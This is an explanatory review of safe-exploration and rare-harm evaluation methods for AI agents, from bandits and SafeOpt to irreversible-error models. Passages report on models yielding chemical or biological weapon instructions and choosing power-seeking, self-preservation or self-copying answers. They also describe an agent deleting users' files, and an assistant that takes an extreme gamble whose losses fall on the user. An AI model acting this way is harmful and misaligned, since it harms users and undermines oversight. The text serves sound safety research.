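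Treating the rare rewards as Poisson counts makes the calculation faster. In four experiments with a 1% error limit and 100 runs each, this cut computing time by a factor of 6 to 12 but required 1% to 13% more trials. The faster method needed about 1 million trials on average for three arms that paid out roughly once in 1,000 trials, and almost 17 million for five arms, the rarest of which paid out roughly once in 100,000.

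The company could apply this method to deletions by treating each one as a large "reward" and looking for the arm with the smallest total. But the method saves computing time without reducing the data needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that any algorithm must observe some non-zero rewards before it can stop, and the number of trials grows in inverse proportion to the reward probability of the arm that gives rewards least often. In advertising, each of these rewards is a sale, but here it is a person losing their files. The algorithm also needs to know in advance the largest reward each arm could give, which here is the worst harm each agent could do.

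### Near misses

A near miss is an event that would have been a catastrophe if something had not stopped it, such as a command to erase the wrong folder that a confirmation prompt blocks. Near misses are more frequent than deletions, so they provide evidence sooner. If the company knew that one deletion occurs for every 20 near misses, it could replace its cap of 1 deletion per 100,000 sessions with a cap of 1 near miss per 5,000. It could then certify an agent after 15,000 sessions without a near miss, instead of 300,000 without a deletion.

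The weak point is the ratio of near misses to deletions. If 1 near miss in 5 ends in a deletion, the same 15,000 sessions only show that the deletion rate is below 1 in 25,000. The company can't estimate the ratio from data without observing deletions, unless it can test the safeguard separately. Some deletions also happen without warning, for example if the agent uses a command that the prompt does not cover. A bandit that penalises near misses would favour an agent that deletes files this way over one that triggers the prompt.

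For language models, the chance that a request produces a harmful answer is a finer measure than a count of near misses. A model's answers are partly random, so a request it has refused a hundred times may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this chance for each of 100 to 1,000 test requests. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest estimates, relating a transformed version of the chance to how rare such requests are, and extends the line to a much larger number of requests.

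The method was tested on requests to Anthropic's Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The goal was to predict the highest chance that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 new requests would get the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give developers a false sense of security.

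The second test covered power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself. Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, and forecast how often those instructions would lead it to pick the harmful answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does when it responds freely.

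The company could run the autonomous agent many times on each of 1,000 test tasks, using copies of users' files, and extrapolate in the same way. This works if the danger rises gradually from task to task. Suppose instead that 1 task in 2,000 contains something that makes the agent delete files 10% of the time, and that all the others are safe. The overall rate is still 1 in 20,000, but there is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 test tasks is dangerous, in which case there would be no line to fit. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test requests and real ones come from the same source.

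### Simulated and offline tests

Tests on copies of files can produce as many deletions as the company needs without harming anyone, but the simulation may not match real use closely. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one distribution using samples from another, provided that the two differ by at most a known amount ε. The allowance for error is ε plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows, so more simulated sessions never reduce it below ε.

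In the file-deletion example, a simulation that is wrong by ε may miss deletions in a fraction ε of sessions, which changes the CVaR at 5% by about 10,000ε. This change stays below 0.25 only if the simulated and real probabilities agree to within 1 in 40,000. Without further assumptions, confirming that they agree this closely would take about 3 billion real sessions, which the company wanted to avoid running.

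Existing logs from the careful agent are even less useful, because they do not record what the autonomous agent would have done in the same sessions. Reweighting the sessions does not help either, because none contains a deletion.

A simulated test is therefore much more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. If the autonomous agent erases a folder in a realistic copy of a user's machine, the company learns that this can happen, and no user loses anything. If the agent completes 300,000 simulated sessions without a deletion, the company can trust that result only as much as it trusts the simulation.

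## How can an algorithm explore without trying unsafe options?

A company can't be certain from simulations or the careful agent's logs how a new agent will behave with real users, so it eventually has to let the new agent act. It can reduce the risk by starting from behaviour it knows is safe and moving away in small steps. Safe-set expansion does this by using results from safe options to work out which similar options must also be safe, trying those, and repeating.

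### From ten actions to twenty

Suppose an agent may take 10 actions in a row before it must ask the user for confirmation. Its harm score is the share of sessions in which it does something the user has to undo, and the company knows this score is 0.001 at 10 actions. The company assumes that each extra action raises the score by at most 0.0002, and it caps the score at 0.003.

At 20 actions the score can be at most 0.001 + 10 × 0.0002 = 0.003, which equals the cap, and at 21 it could reach 0.0032. The rule therefore certifies every limit up to 20, although no user has yet had an agent with a limit above 10.

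The company then tests a limit of 20 actions. If 24 of 16,000 sessions cause harm, the observed score is 0.0015, and with 95% confidence the true score is below about 0.002. That leaves room for five more actions, so the company tests a limit of 25 next. It stops raising the limit once the upper confidence bound passes 0.0028, because one more action could then exceed the cap.

The rule's safety depends on the figure of 0.0002. If the company had guessed 0.0001 instead, the rule would have certified 30 actions at the first step, even though the true score there could be 0.005.

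A sudden jump in the harm score does even more damage. Suppose the agent tends to start tidying up folders from the sixteenth action on, and the score rises from 0.002 to 0.01. The data from 10 actions contain no sign of this, so the rule still certifies 20. The first 1,000 sessions at that limit would harm about ten users, when the cap allows three. The company would notice and go back to the lower limit, which is acceptable only because these users can undo the harm.

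### SafeOpt

The best-known algorithm of this type is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* for problems such as choosing a therapy without causing a patient pain. Each option has one unknown value, such as the patient's response to the treatment. The algorithm looks for the option with the highest value, and every option it tries must have a value of at least the safety threshold h.

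SafeOpt needs a starting set that contains at least one safe option, a measure of distance between options, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the value can change per unit of distance (0.0002 in the example above). It predicts values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar options have similar values and gives each option an estimate and a margin of error. Each round has five steps.

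1. The algorithm calculates a lower and an upper confidence bound for every option.
2. It adds an option to the safe set if some option already there has a lower bound that stays at or above h after subtracting L times the distance between the two.
3. It marks the safe options that might be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as every safe option's lower bound.
4. It marks the safe options that might expand the set. An option qualifies if, supposing its value were as high as its upper bound, it would certify at least one new option.
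5. Among all marked options, it tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

Step 4 distinguishes SafeOpt from running UCB inside the safe set. Sui and colleagues tested that simpler method on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points for each. UCB sometimes got stuck because it never tried mediocre options at the edge of the safe set, even when trying them would have shown that better options beyond them were safe. SafeOpt had lower regret on average.

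The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm tries only safe options and, after enough rounds, identifies an option within ε of the best one it could have reached safely. The number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε requires at least four times as many rounds.

The second promise covers only options that SafeOpt can reach. If an unsafe region lies between the starting point and the best option, SafeOpt can't cross it, and Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm with the same information could certify that options on the far side are safe. In their simulations, an unconstrained algorithm found better options than SafeOpt could reach, but it tried unsafe ones to find them.

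Another test of SafeOpt used film ratings and counted any film rated below the overall average as unsafe. One user had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score. Starting from that film, SafeOpt recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. The unconstrained algorithm's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 rounds with many users, SafeOpt very rarely recommended an unsafe film. It gave similar results on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where the options were positions for stimulating electrodes.

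The original SafeOpt uses the value it maximises as the measure of safety too. A company would want to maximise completed tasks and cap harm separately. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to handle separate safety measures and uses it to tune robots.

### Guarantees that disappear in the software

SafeOpt's safety depends on confidence bounds that contain the true values, but practitioners have departed from the bounds in the theorem. The original formula multiplies the model's standard deviation by a number that grows with the square root of 300 × γ × ln³(t/δ), where t is the round and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about the unknown function. Even if γ were only 1, the multiplier in round 10 would be about 211 for δ = 5%, giving a range so wide that it would rarely certify any option as safe.

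Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has set its confidence bounds by a rule of thumb, usually a constant multiplier such as 2, which removes the safety guarantee. In their simulations, such constants led to significant violations of the bounds even on fairly easy problems.

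Newer formulas give valid bounds that are only slightly wider than the usual rules of thumb, and Fiedler and colleagues built a version of SafeOpt around them. But these formulas still require an upper limit on the function's norm, a number measuring how complicated the function is under the chosen model of smoothness. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. In their experiments, a wrong limit caused significant safety violations.

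LoSBO, a version of SafeOpt, certifies options as safe using only the Lipschitz constant and a known limit on measurement error. It uses the Gaussian process only to decide which certified option to try. Engineers can often get the constant and the error limit from physics or a detailed simulation. In tests on artificial functions, LoSBO stayed safe and performed very well compared with other versions of SafeOpt.

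LoSBO would not work for a harm that either happens or doesn't. If an agent deletes files once in 20,000 sessions, a session with a deletion is recorded as 1 although the true rate is 0.00005, so the measurement error can be almost 1. LoSBO has to assume that any clean session might be off by that much, so it would never certify an option as safe.

### Learning the limit before using it

Linearity is a stronger assumption than smoothness and permits larger steps. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* assumes that each action has known features and that its loss and harm both depend linearly on the same unknown weights. The learner observes only the loss, which it uses to estimate the weights and, from them, the harm. The paper's algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases.

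1. In the first, it chooses at random among actions that would be safe whatever the weights were, given a known limit on their size.
2. In the second, it keeps the set of all weights that fit the data. It considers only actions that are safe under every weight in the set, and among these it picks the one with the lowest loss under the most favourable weight.

Suppose, for simplicity, that harm equals the number of actions an agent takes multiplied by an unknown factor of at most 0.0003. If harm is capped at 0.003, Safe-LUCB can use any limit up to 10 actions in its first phase. If later data lower the bound on the factor to 0.00012, the algorithm can go straight to a limit of 25 in the second phase, without testing anything in between. SafeOpt would have to raise the limit gradually, because it assumes only that neighbouring limits cause similar harm. But if harm rises faster than proportionally,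 Safe-LUCB's jump to 25 could be unsafe.

The regret depends on the safety gap, the margin by which the best safe action stays under the cap. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, an initial phase whose length grows logarithmically with the number of rounds is enough to certify that the best action is safe. Regret over T rounds is then of order √T, the same as without the constraint. If the gap is zero or unknown, the bound rises to order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring logarithms and constants, this raises the regret bound from 1,000 to 10,000.

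The exponent comes from balancing two sources of regret. A first phase of T′ rounds adds at most about T′ to the regret. Afterwards, the certified set still falls short of the true safe set by an amount proportional to 1/√T′, which adds about T/√T′ over the remaining rounds. The two amounts balance when T′ is about T^(2/3). A variant called GSLUCB estimates the gap during the first phase and ends that phase early if the gap is large. In simulations, it did better than plain Safe-LUCB with an unknown gap, but it has no separate proof of lower regret.

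SafeOpt has no regret bound. It is designed to find a good option by the end, and its theorem allows poor choices along the way as long as they are safe.

### No worse than the baseline in any round

A stage-wise constraint requires the chosen action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's in every round, not just in total.

The algorithm cannot save up a budget, so it has to learn from very small departures. The method in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* plays

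(1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random direction

until it has learned enough to certify other actions. The share ρ is αr/(S + r) when the baseline always earns r and no random direction can earn less than −S. With α = 0.1, r = 0.6 and S = 1, ρ is 0.0375, so each exploratory action is more than 96% baseline. Even if the random part did as badly as possible, the reward would be 0.9625 × 0.6 − 0.0375 = 0.54, exactly the required minimum. Once the data cover every direction well enough, the algorithm switches to the most promising action that it can certify.

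In that setting, a network of learners shares estimates with neighbours, and the constraint adds only lower-order terms to the regret. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) applies the same constraint to many related tasks at once. Its algorithm also begins by mixing small random steps into the baseline. It then estimates the few underlying factors that the tasks share and picks the action that looks best under those estimates. It consistently satisfied the constraint on artificial data and film ratings. The analysis assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a bell curve, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive once the algorithm starts choosing actions deliberately. Both methods treat the baseline's reward as known.

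Mixing works for a price, which can change by 4%, but each session has to go to one agent or the other. The constraint also compares only mean rewards, so it would not exclude the autonomous agent.

### When actions change the situation

In all of these models, an action affects only its own round. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state, which is the situation in which the learner makes its next choice. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a conservative constraint should mean in this setting.

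The most natural constraint is that the rewards received so far never fall below (1 − α) times what the baseline would have received. No algorithm can guarantee this, because even the best policy can be unlucky. Suppose the autonomous agent replaces the careful one for a single session. The autonomous agent fails 34% of the time, and the careful agent would have succeeded 60% of the time, so if the two outcomes are independent, there is a 20% chance that the autonomous agent breaks the constraint immediately, even though it is the better agent. To allow for luck, the constraint would need a margin that grows with the square root of the number of steps. Du and colleagues could guarantee received rewards in a bandit because, in their setting, the floor is fixed in advance and a round with the baseline always earns enough to keep up with it.

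Garcelon and colleagues treat the sequence of policies that the algorithm has actually used as fixed, and require that its expected total reward from the starting state be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. They reject two other definitions. Comparing the policies' long-run average rewards ignores performance in the meantime, which can be much worse. Averaging over everything the algorithm might have done is meaningful but impossible to check, because the learner observes only one run.

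Returning to the baseline may no longer refill the budget. Suppose the autonomous agent reorganises a user's folders, and the company then switches the user back to the careful agent. The careful agent has to work with folders it would never have created, and it completes 40% of sessions instead of 60%. At α = 0.1, each baseline session then reduces the budget by 0.14 instead of adding 0.06.

CUCRL2 works in episodes. At the start of each episode, it finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable model that fits the data. It then adds up pessimistic estimates for all the policies used so far and for the proposed one. If the total passes the test, it follows the proposed policy for the whole episode. Otherwise it follows the baseline. Since it cannot switch partway through, it has to allow for the longest possible episode, which is one step longer than the previous one.

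Regret is of order √T, the same as without the constraint. But the time spent on the baseline can grow in proportion to √T, whereas for conservative bandits it grows at most logarithmically. In a simulated stockroom with space for six items, the baseline earned 0.565 per month in the long run, and the best policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 met the constraint at every value of α tested. The unconstrained algorithm broke it many times early on, mostly when α was small.

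The proofs assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, whichever policy it follows. The regret bound depends on the longest average time this can take. If an agent irrecoverably deletes a user's files, no policy leads back to the earlier state, so that time is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues put the safe fallback to work inside each episode. Their method, SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a "prior policy" that is safe but not very good. It might come from a simulator or from old data. An exploring policy acts first, and SOOPER keeps a count of the cost, its measure of harm, since the start of the episode. Before each action it adds two numbers:

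cost so far + pessimistic estimate of all future cost if the prior policy takes over after this action

If the sum is below the cost limit, the exploring policy takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy acts instead. With a limit of 10, a cost so far of 6 and an estimate of 3, exploration continues. If the next action would raise the estimate to 4.5, the total would be 10.5 and the prior policy would step in. (Strictly, the method also discounts later costs.)

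The exploring policy learns in a simulation built from real data. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would have stepped in, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding an intervention only when it can outperform the prior policy. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain leads it to collect data that enlarge the safe set. Earlier methods typically enlarged the safe set before pursuing the task, and could perform arbitrarily badly in the meantime. SOOPER does both at once, which lets Wendl and colleagues prove that regret is sublinear over all of training while every episode stays within the cost limit.

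In five simulated tasks, the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five, and it matched or beat every other method that did so. It also worked with camera images as input, and when starting from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. In the hardest test, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, it learned to earn about twice the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout training.

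The theorem again needs a known bound on the norm, which Fiedler and colleagues say engineers cannot derive. The experiments instead measured uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagreed, so the race car results are evidence that the method can work, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The cost limit also applies to the expected cost of an episode, so a rare disaster is still possible. The car went back to the start after each run, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without such resets as an open problem.

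### The file-deletion example

Each of these methods needs a safe starting point and a measure of reward or harm that arrives often enough to learn from. All except CUCRL2 also rely on some form of smoothness to judge untried options. CUCRL2 learns about each state by visiting it, so it instead needs every state to be recoverable.

| Method | Safe start | Basis for judging untried options | What the learner measures |
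|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | At least one safe option | Value changes by at most L per unit of distance | The value that must stay above h |
| Safe-LUCB | Actions that are safe under all possible weights | Harm is a weighted sum of known features | A loss that depends on the same weights |
| Stage-wise conservative bandits | A baseline with known reward | Reward is a weighted sum of known features | Reward |
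| CUCRL2 | A baseline policy with known long-run reward | None, but every state must be recoverable | Reward |
| SOOPER | A prior policy that can take over from any state | Known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change | The cost of each step |

The careful agent gives the company its safe start. Smoothness is harder to establish because the careful and autonomous agents are separate products with no measure of distance between them. The company would have to create a scale, such as the number of actions an agent can take before asking for confirmation. Suppose this limit is 10 for the careful agent and 110 for the autonomous one, and the deletion rate rises evenly from zero to 1 in 20,000 between them. Each extra action then adds 1 in 2 million to the rate, so with a cap of 1 in 100,000, the highest safe limit is 30 actions.

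Even if the company knew that slope, it would have to measure deletions before it could certify anything. After 600,000 sessions with the careful agent and no deletions, it could be 95% confident that the deletion rate was at most 1 in 200,000. That leaves room for ten extra actions. In another 600,000 sessions at 20 actions, about three users would lose their files, and three deletions would put the upper confidence bound at about 1 in 77,000, above the cap. Expansion would stop there, at a limit that is safe by the company's own definition. The method would have worked as intended, but adding ten actions would have taken 1.2 million sessions.

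If the rate jumps instead, the method fails at its first step. Suppose all the deletions happen because an agent allowed 15 or more actions can finish a bulk clean-up of a user's disk. Based on the 600,000 clean sessions, the method would still certify a limit of 20 actions, where the true rate is already 1 in 20,000, five times the cap. Sui and colleagues call safe exploration without any assumptions about the unknown function "clearly a hopeless task", and the company has no data to check the assumption it would be making.

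## What can be guaranteed if one mistake cannot be repaired?

Safe-set expansion avoids unsafe options by assuming that similar options cause similar harm. If a single mistake can be permanent, no algorithm can guarantee good results without some assumption of this kind. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell".

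### Heaven or Hell

A learner has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward in every later round and the other to low reward, whatever the learner does afterwards. The learner cannot tell beforehand which is which.

Suppose the first action leads permanently to either Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per round, or Hell, which gives 0. Any rule that picks the action leading to Heaven will pick the one leading to Hell if the two are swapped. Averaged over both versions, the learner loses half a point per round forever, the same as if it tossed a coin. Trying each action once, as UCB does at the start, does not help because the first trial may be the irreparable mistake.

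In the bandit version, one action has an unboundedly good reward and the other an unboundedly bad one. Adding a third action that does nothing would let the learner avoid the bad reward, but the learner could then miss the good one.

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues point out that this assumption can be made less obviously, by comparing the learner only with the best it could do from its current state. A learner permanently trapped in a terrible state then counts as successful, because no action there is better than any other. Other researchers give the learner prior knowledge, such as a complete list of forbidden actions, or let it ask a human for help.

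Liaw and Plaut study a learner that cannot ask a human for help. It can always decline to act, and it can measure how unfamiliar a situation is.

### Commit or abstain

In each round, the learner sees an input, such as a description of a task, and chooses between two actions. If it abstains, it earns 0. If it commits, it follows a policy it learned earlier and earns a reward that is at most 1 on average but has no lower limit. Abstaining therefore gives up at most 1 per round on average, while committing can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut justify this asymmetry by arguing that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit.

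The learner observes the reward, with noise, only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining. The model makes three further assumptions.

- Each input is a point in a space with n dimensions. The most familiar input lies at the origin, where committing earns a positive reward, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is.
- The average reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.
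- The inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

Suppose L is 1 and committing at the origin earns 0.7. Committing then earns at least −2.3 at distance 3, but could earn as little as −999.3 at distance 1,000. Being close to a familiar input therefore limits how much the learner can lose, even though losses have no overall limit.

### Committing in the first round

Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The proof has four steps.

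1. Let committing earn 1 − L × distance, which satisfies all the assumptions.
2. If the first input lies at distance d, a learner that commits loses at least Ld − 1 compared with abstaining.
3. Averaged over all possible first inputs, the loss is at least L × (average distance) − 1.
4. For some distributions the average distance is infinite, so the expected loss is infinite too. Later rounds can't reduce it, because no round has negative regret.

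One such distribution is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Half of its draws lie within distance 1 of the centre, 0.64% lie beyond 100 and 0.064% beyond 1,000. A loss ten times as large is only a tenth as likely, so losses between 100 and 1,000 add as much to the average as those between 1,000 and 10,000, and the same is true of every further tenfold range.

The same argument works if the learner commits with some fixed probability, or abstains for a fixed number of rounds before its first commit. It fails if the average distance is finite, because the expected loss from a first commit is then finite too, though it may be very large.

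### When every input is unfamiliar

Caution cannot always protect the learner. Suppose an experiment lasts 1,000 rounds, L is 1 and every input lies at distance 1,000. A coin toss decides whether committing always earns 1 or instead earns 1 − 1,000 = −999 on these inputs.

Until the learner first commits, it has no information about which world it is in. If it ever commits, it has a 50% chance of losing 999, so its expected regret is at least 499.5. If it never commits, it has a 50% chance of missing 1,000 rounds that would each have earned 1, so its expected regret is 500. With 2,000 rounds and inputs at distance 2,000, both figures double. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds whatever the learner does, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here.

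The construction places the inputs farther away in longer experiments, so one bad commit always loses about as much as the whole experiment could gain. If the distribution of inputs stays fixed, a cautious learner can do better.

### Where the algorithm allows itself to learn

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only near the origin. Its trusted region contains every input within distance ln T of the origin, where T is the number of rounds. The algorithm divides this region into cubic bins with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).

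1. If the input lies outside the trusted region, the algorithm abstains.
2. Otherwise, it finds the input's bin and calculates an upper limit on the reward for committing there. The limit is the average reward seen in that bin, plus an allowance for chance, plus an allowance for how much the reward can vary within the bin.
3. If the upper limit is below 0, the bin is certified as harmful, and the algorithm abstains there from then on.
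4. If not, it commits and updates the bin's average.

With a million rounds and one dimension, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,800 bins, each 0.01 wide. If L is 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, certifying a bin as harmful typically takes about 115 commits when its mean reward is −1 and two when it is −10.

Inside the region, the algorithm is optimistic. It commits in every untried bin and keeps committing there until the evidence against the bin is strong. Its caution comes from the border, which limits the average loss from any commit to about 13.8 in this example.

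The border also limits the loss when the algorithm's estimates are misleading. Liaw and Plaut show that this happens with probability at most 1/T. Even such a small probability can matter when losses are unlimited, so it can't be neglected as it would be in an ordinary proof. Here a run with misleading estimates loses at most about L × ln T per round, so over T rounds these runs add only about L × ln T to the expected regret.

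### What the caution costs

The algorithm loses reward in three ways. It commits in clearly harmful bins until it has enough evidence to stop. In bins where the reward is close to zero, it may never get enough evidence to stop, although each commit there loses little. It also abstains outside the region, where committing might have earned up to 1.

Smaller bins reduce the loss in the doubtful bins, because the reward varies less within each one, but there are then more harmful bins to learn about separately. If w is the length of a bin's side, the first loss grows roughly as 1/w^(n+1) and the second as wT. They balance when w is T^(−1/(n+2)). Ignoring logarithms and constants, the total is then

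T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × (share of inputs beyond distance ln T)

The first term depends heavily on the number of dimensions, as the table shows for a million rounds.

| Dimensions | Exponent | First term | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 6/7 | 139,000 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 101/102 | 873,000 | 0.87 |

A learner that always abstained would lose at most 1 per round, so the bound for 100 dimensions is barely better than always abstaining. In ten dimensions, the region contains about 6 × 10^16 bins for a million inputs. Unless the inputs cluster tightly, almost every one falls in a bin that the algorithm has never tried, so the algorithm commits almost everywhere inside the region and its only protection is the region's border.

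The full bound also multiplies the first term by a logarithmic factor, (ln T)^(n+1). For a million rounds in one dimension, this factor is about 190 and raises the term to 1.9 million, more than a learner could lose by abstaining in every round. Ignoring constants, the one-dimensional bound becomes useful after about 25 million rounds. In ten dimensions, the number of rounds required has about 390 digits. These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithm can do much better on a particular problem.

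The second term depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If distances follow a bell curve, it shrinks to almost nothing. With Cauchy inputs, 4.6% lie beyond distance 13.8, so abstaining there could add up to 46,000 to the regret over a million rounds. Roughly halving that share takes a region twice as wide, which the algorithm uses only when T reaches a trillion. A company that knows how the inputs are distributed can choose a better radius than ln T.

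### One-dimensional simulations

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on artificial one-dimensional inputs, with up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs per setting. The inputs came from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution. Committing earned either 1 everywhere or 1 − distance. They compared the algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard version of UCB that divides the inputs into bins but ignores distance.

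When committing always earned 1, UCB and the cautious algorithm both did well. But the cautious algorithm abstains by design on the roughly 5% of Cauchy inputs outside its region, so it missed about 24,000 in reward over 500,000 rounds.

When the reward fell with distance, the best policy was to commit only within distance 1 of the origin. Always committing did terribly. Always abstaining did better, but its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, by about 0.28 per round on average with Cauchy inputs. UCB did well with normally distributed inputs, because very distant inputs almost never occurred, but extremely badly with Cauchy inputs. The cautious algorithm learned where to commit in both cases. It certified many bins as harmful early on and few after that.

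These tests support the main claim that caution matters when unfamiliar inputs are both common and dangerous. Liaw and Plaut describe the tests as basic and say they could not find another risk-sensitive algorithm for a fair comparison. The tests also cover only one dimension, where the guarantee is strongest.

### An error that a longer experiment makes affordable

The algorithm needs the number of rounds, the size of the noise and L as inputs. Restarting with a doubled horizon, a standard technique, removes the first requirement, but Liaw and Plaut leave removing the other two as open problems. They also note that real inputs may drift over time and that real rewards may change abruptly. The algorithm also wastes information, since it doesn't use a commit in one bin to learn about the next, even though smoothness implies that the rewards are similar.

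Liaw and Plaut's most important admission is that, in their model, any error stops being catastrophic if the horizon is long enough. A loss of 1,000 wipes out everything the learner could earn in 1,000 rounds, but at most 0.1% of what it could earn in a million rounds.

The algorithm's trusted region has a radius of 6.9 for a thousand rounds, 13.8 for a million and 20.7 for a billion, so it accepts larger losses when it expects a longer run. That makes sense when the losses are money, but a user who has lost their files is no better off if the company plans to run the agent for another year. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling catastrophes as traps, states that the learner can never leave, as in Heaven or Hell.

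### Ruin as the irreparable mistake

In a survival bandit, the learner starts with some capital, each reward adds to or subtracts from it, and the experiment ends for good if the capital reaches zero. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, give the examples of an investor who goes bankrupt and a medical trial that has to stop because the treatments do too much harm.

A longer horizon T makes ruin worse, because the learner loses all the rewards it could still have earned. If the starting capital is small, the chance of early ruin does not shrink as T grows, so two policies with different chances of ruin can differ in total reward by an amount proportional to T. Riou and colleagues prove that for every policy there is a set of arms on which another policy does better by an amount proportional to T. They therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat on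 one set of arms without doing worse on another.

Their main results cover rewards of −1, 0 and 1. If the learner plays only one arm, and that arm wins more often than it loses, the chance of ever being ruined is

(chance of −1 / chance of +1)^capital

With several unknown arms, Riou and colleagues' method gives each arm a share of the capital and stops playing an arm once it has lost its share. The learner is ruined only if every arm loses its share, so the chance of ruin is the product of the arms' chances of losing their shares. They prove that any policy with a lower chance of ruin than this method on some sets of arms has a higher chance on others.

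Their simulation had three arms, a starting capital of 9 and 20,000 rounds.

| Arm | Chance of −1 | Chance of +1 | Mean reward | Chance of losing a share of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 51% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| C | 60% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

The chance of ruin is 0.512 × 0.125 × 1 = 6.4%. A learner that knew the odds would start with arm B, which has a 0.2% chance of ever losing all 9 points, and switch to the more profitable arm A after building up enough capital. Without knowing the odds, a learner has to use some of its capital to estimate them.

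With the capital shared out, arm A would lose its 3 points at some stage in about half of all runs, and the learner would abandon its best arm for good. Riou and colleagues' full algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, solves this by dividing the capital again each time the capital passes a further threshold, which gives abandoned arms another chance. It ran out of capital in 4.5% of 200 simulated runs, compared with 10% for ordinary UCB and 30% for a version of Thompson sampling. It also had clearly the lowest regret.

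Survival bandits do not need a safe fallback, so they suit a company that would run out of money by doing nothing. Riou and colleagues exclude arms that never lose from their main analysis because the problem is easy if such an arm exists. They consider conservative bandits unsuitable for their setting because those algorithms rely on a baseline arm. Liaw and Plaut's learner, by contrast, always has a harmless option.

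### A learner with little left to lose

The threat of ruin doesn't always make a learner careful. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse an agent that knows all the odds and maximises its expected total reward until its capital runs out. The agent ignores any part of a loss beyond its remaining capital, because it can lose no more than it has.

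Their example is an AI assistant that can reply to a user in three ways. Its capital is the user's satisfaction, and the conversation ends if that satisfaction reaches zero.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Mean reward | Mean with capital of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

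With one round left and a capital of 10, the assistant counts a result of −20 or −100 as a loss of 10. It therefore chooses the extreme answer, which has the best odds of earning 10, even though the user would bear the whole loss of 100.

With many rounds left, survival is worth more than one good answer, so the assistant asks for more detail while its capital is low and switches to the moderate answer once it has enough to survive a bad outcome. In this example, it stops choosing the extreme answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

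A larger penalty would not change the assistant's choice in the one-round case, because −1,000 also counts as −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer has to raise the reward for a safer outcome instead, and that this can work only if some safe action never leads to the outcomes the risky action produces. Here, a large enough bonus for the neutral outcome would make the assistant ask for more detail. Their analysis describes the incentives of perfectly rational agents who know the odds, so it does not predict how a particular AI system will behave.

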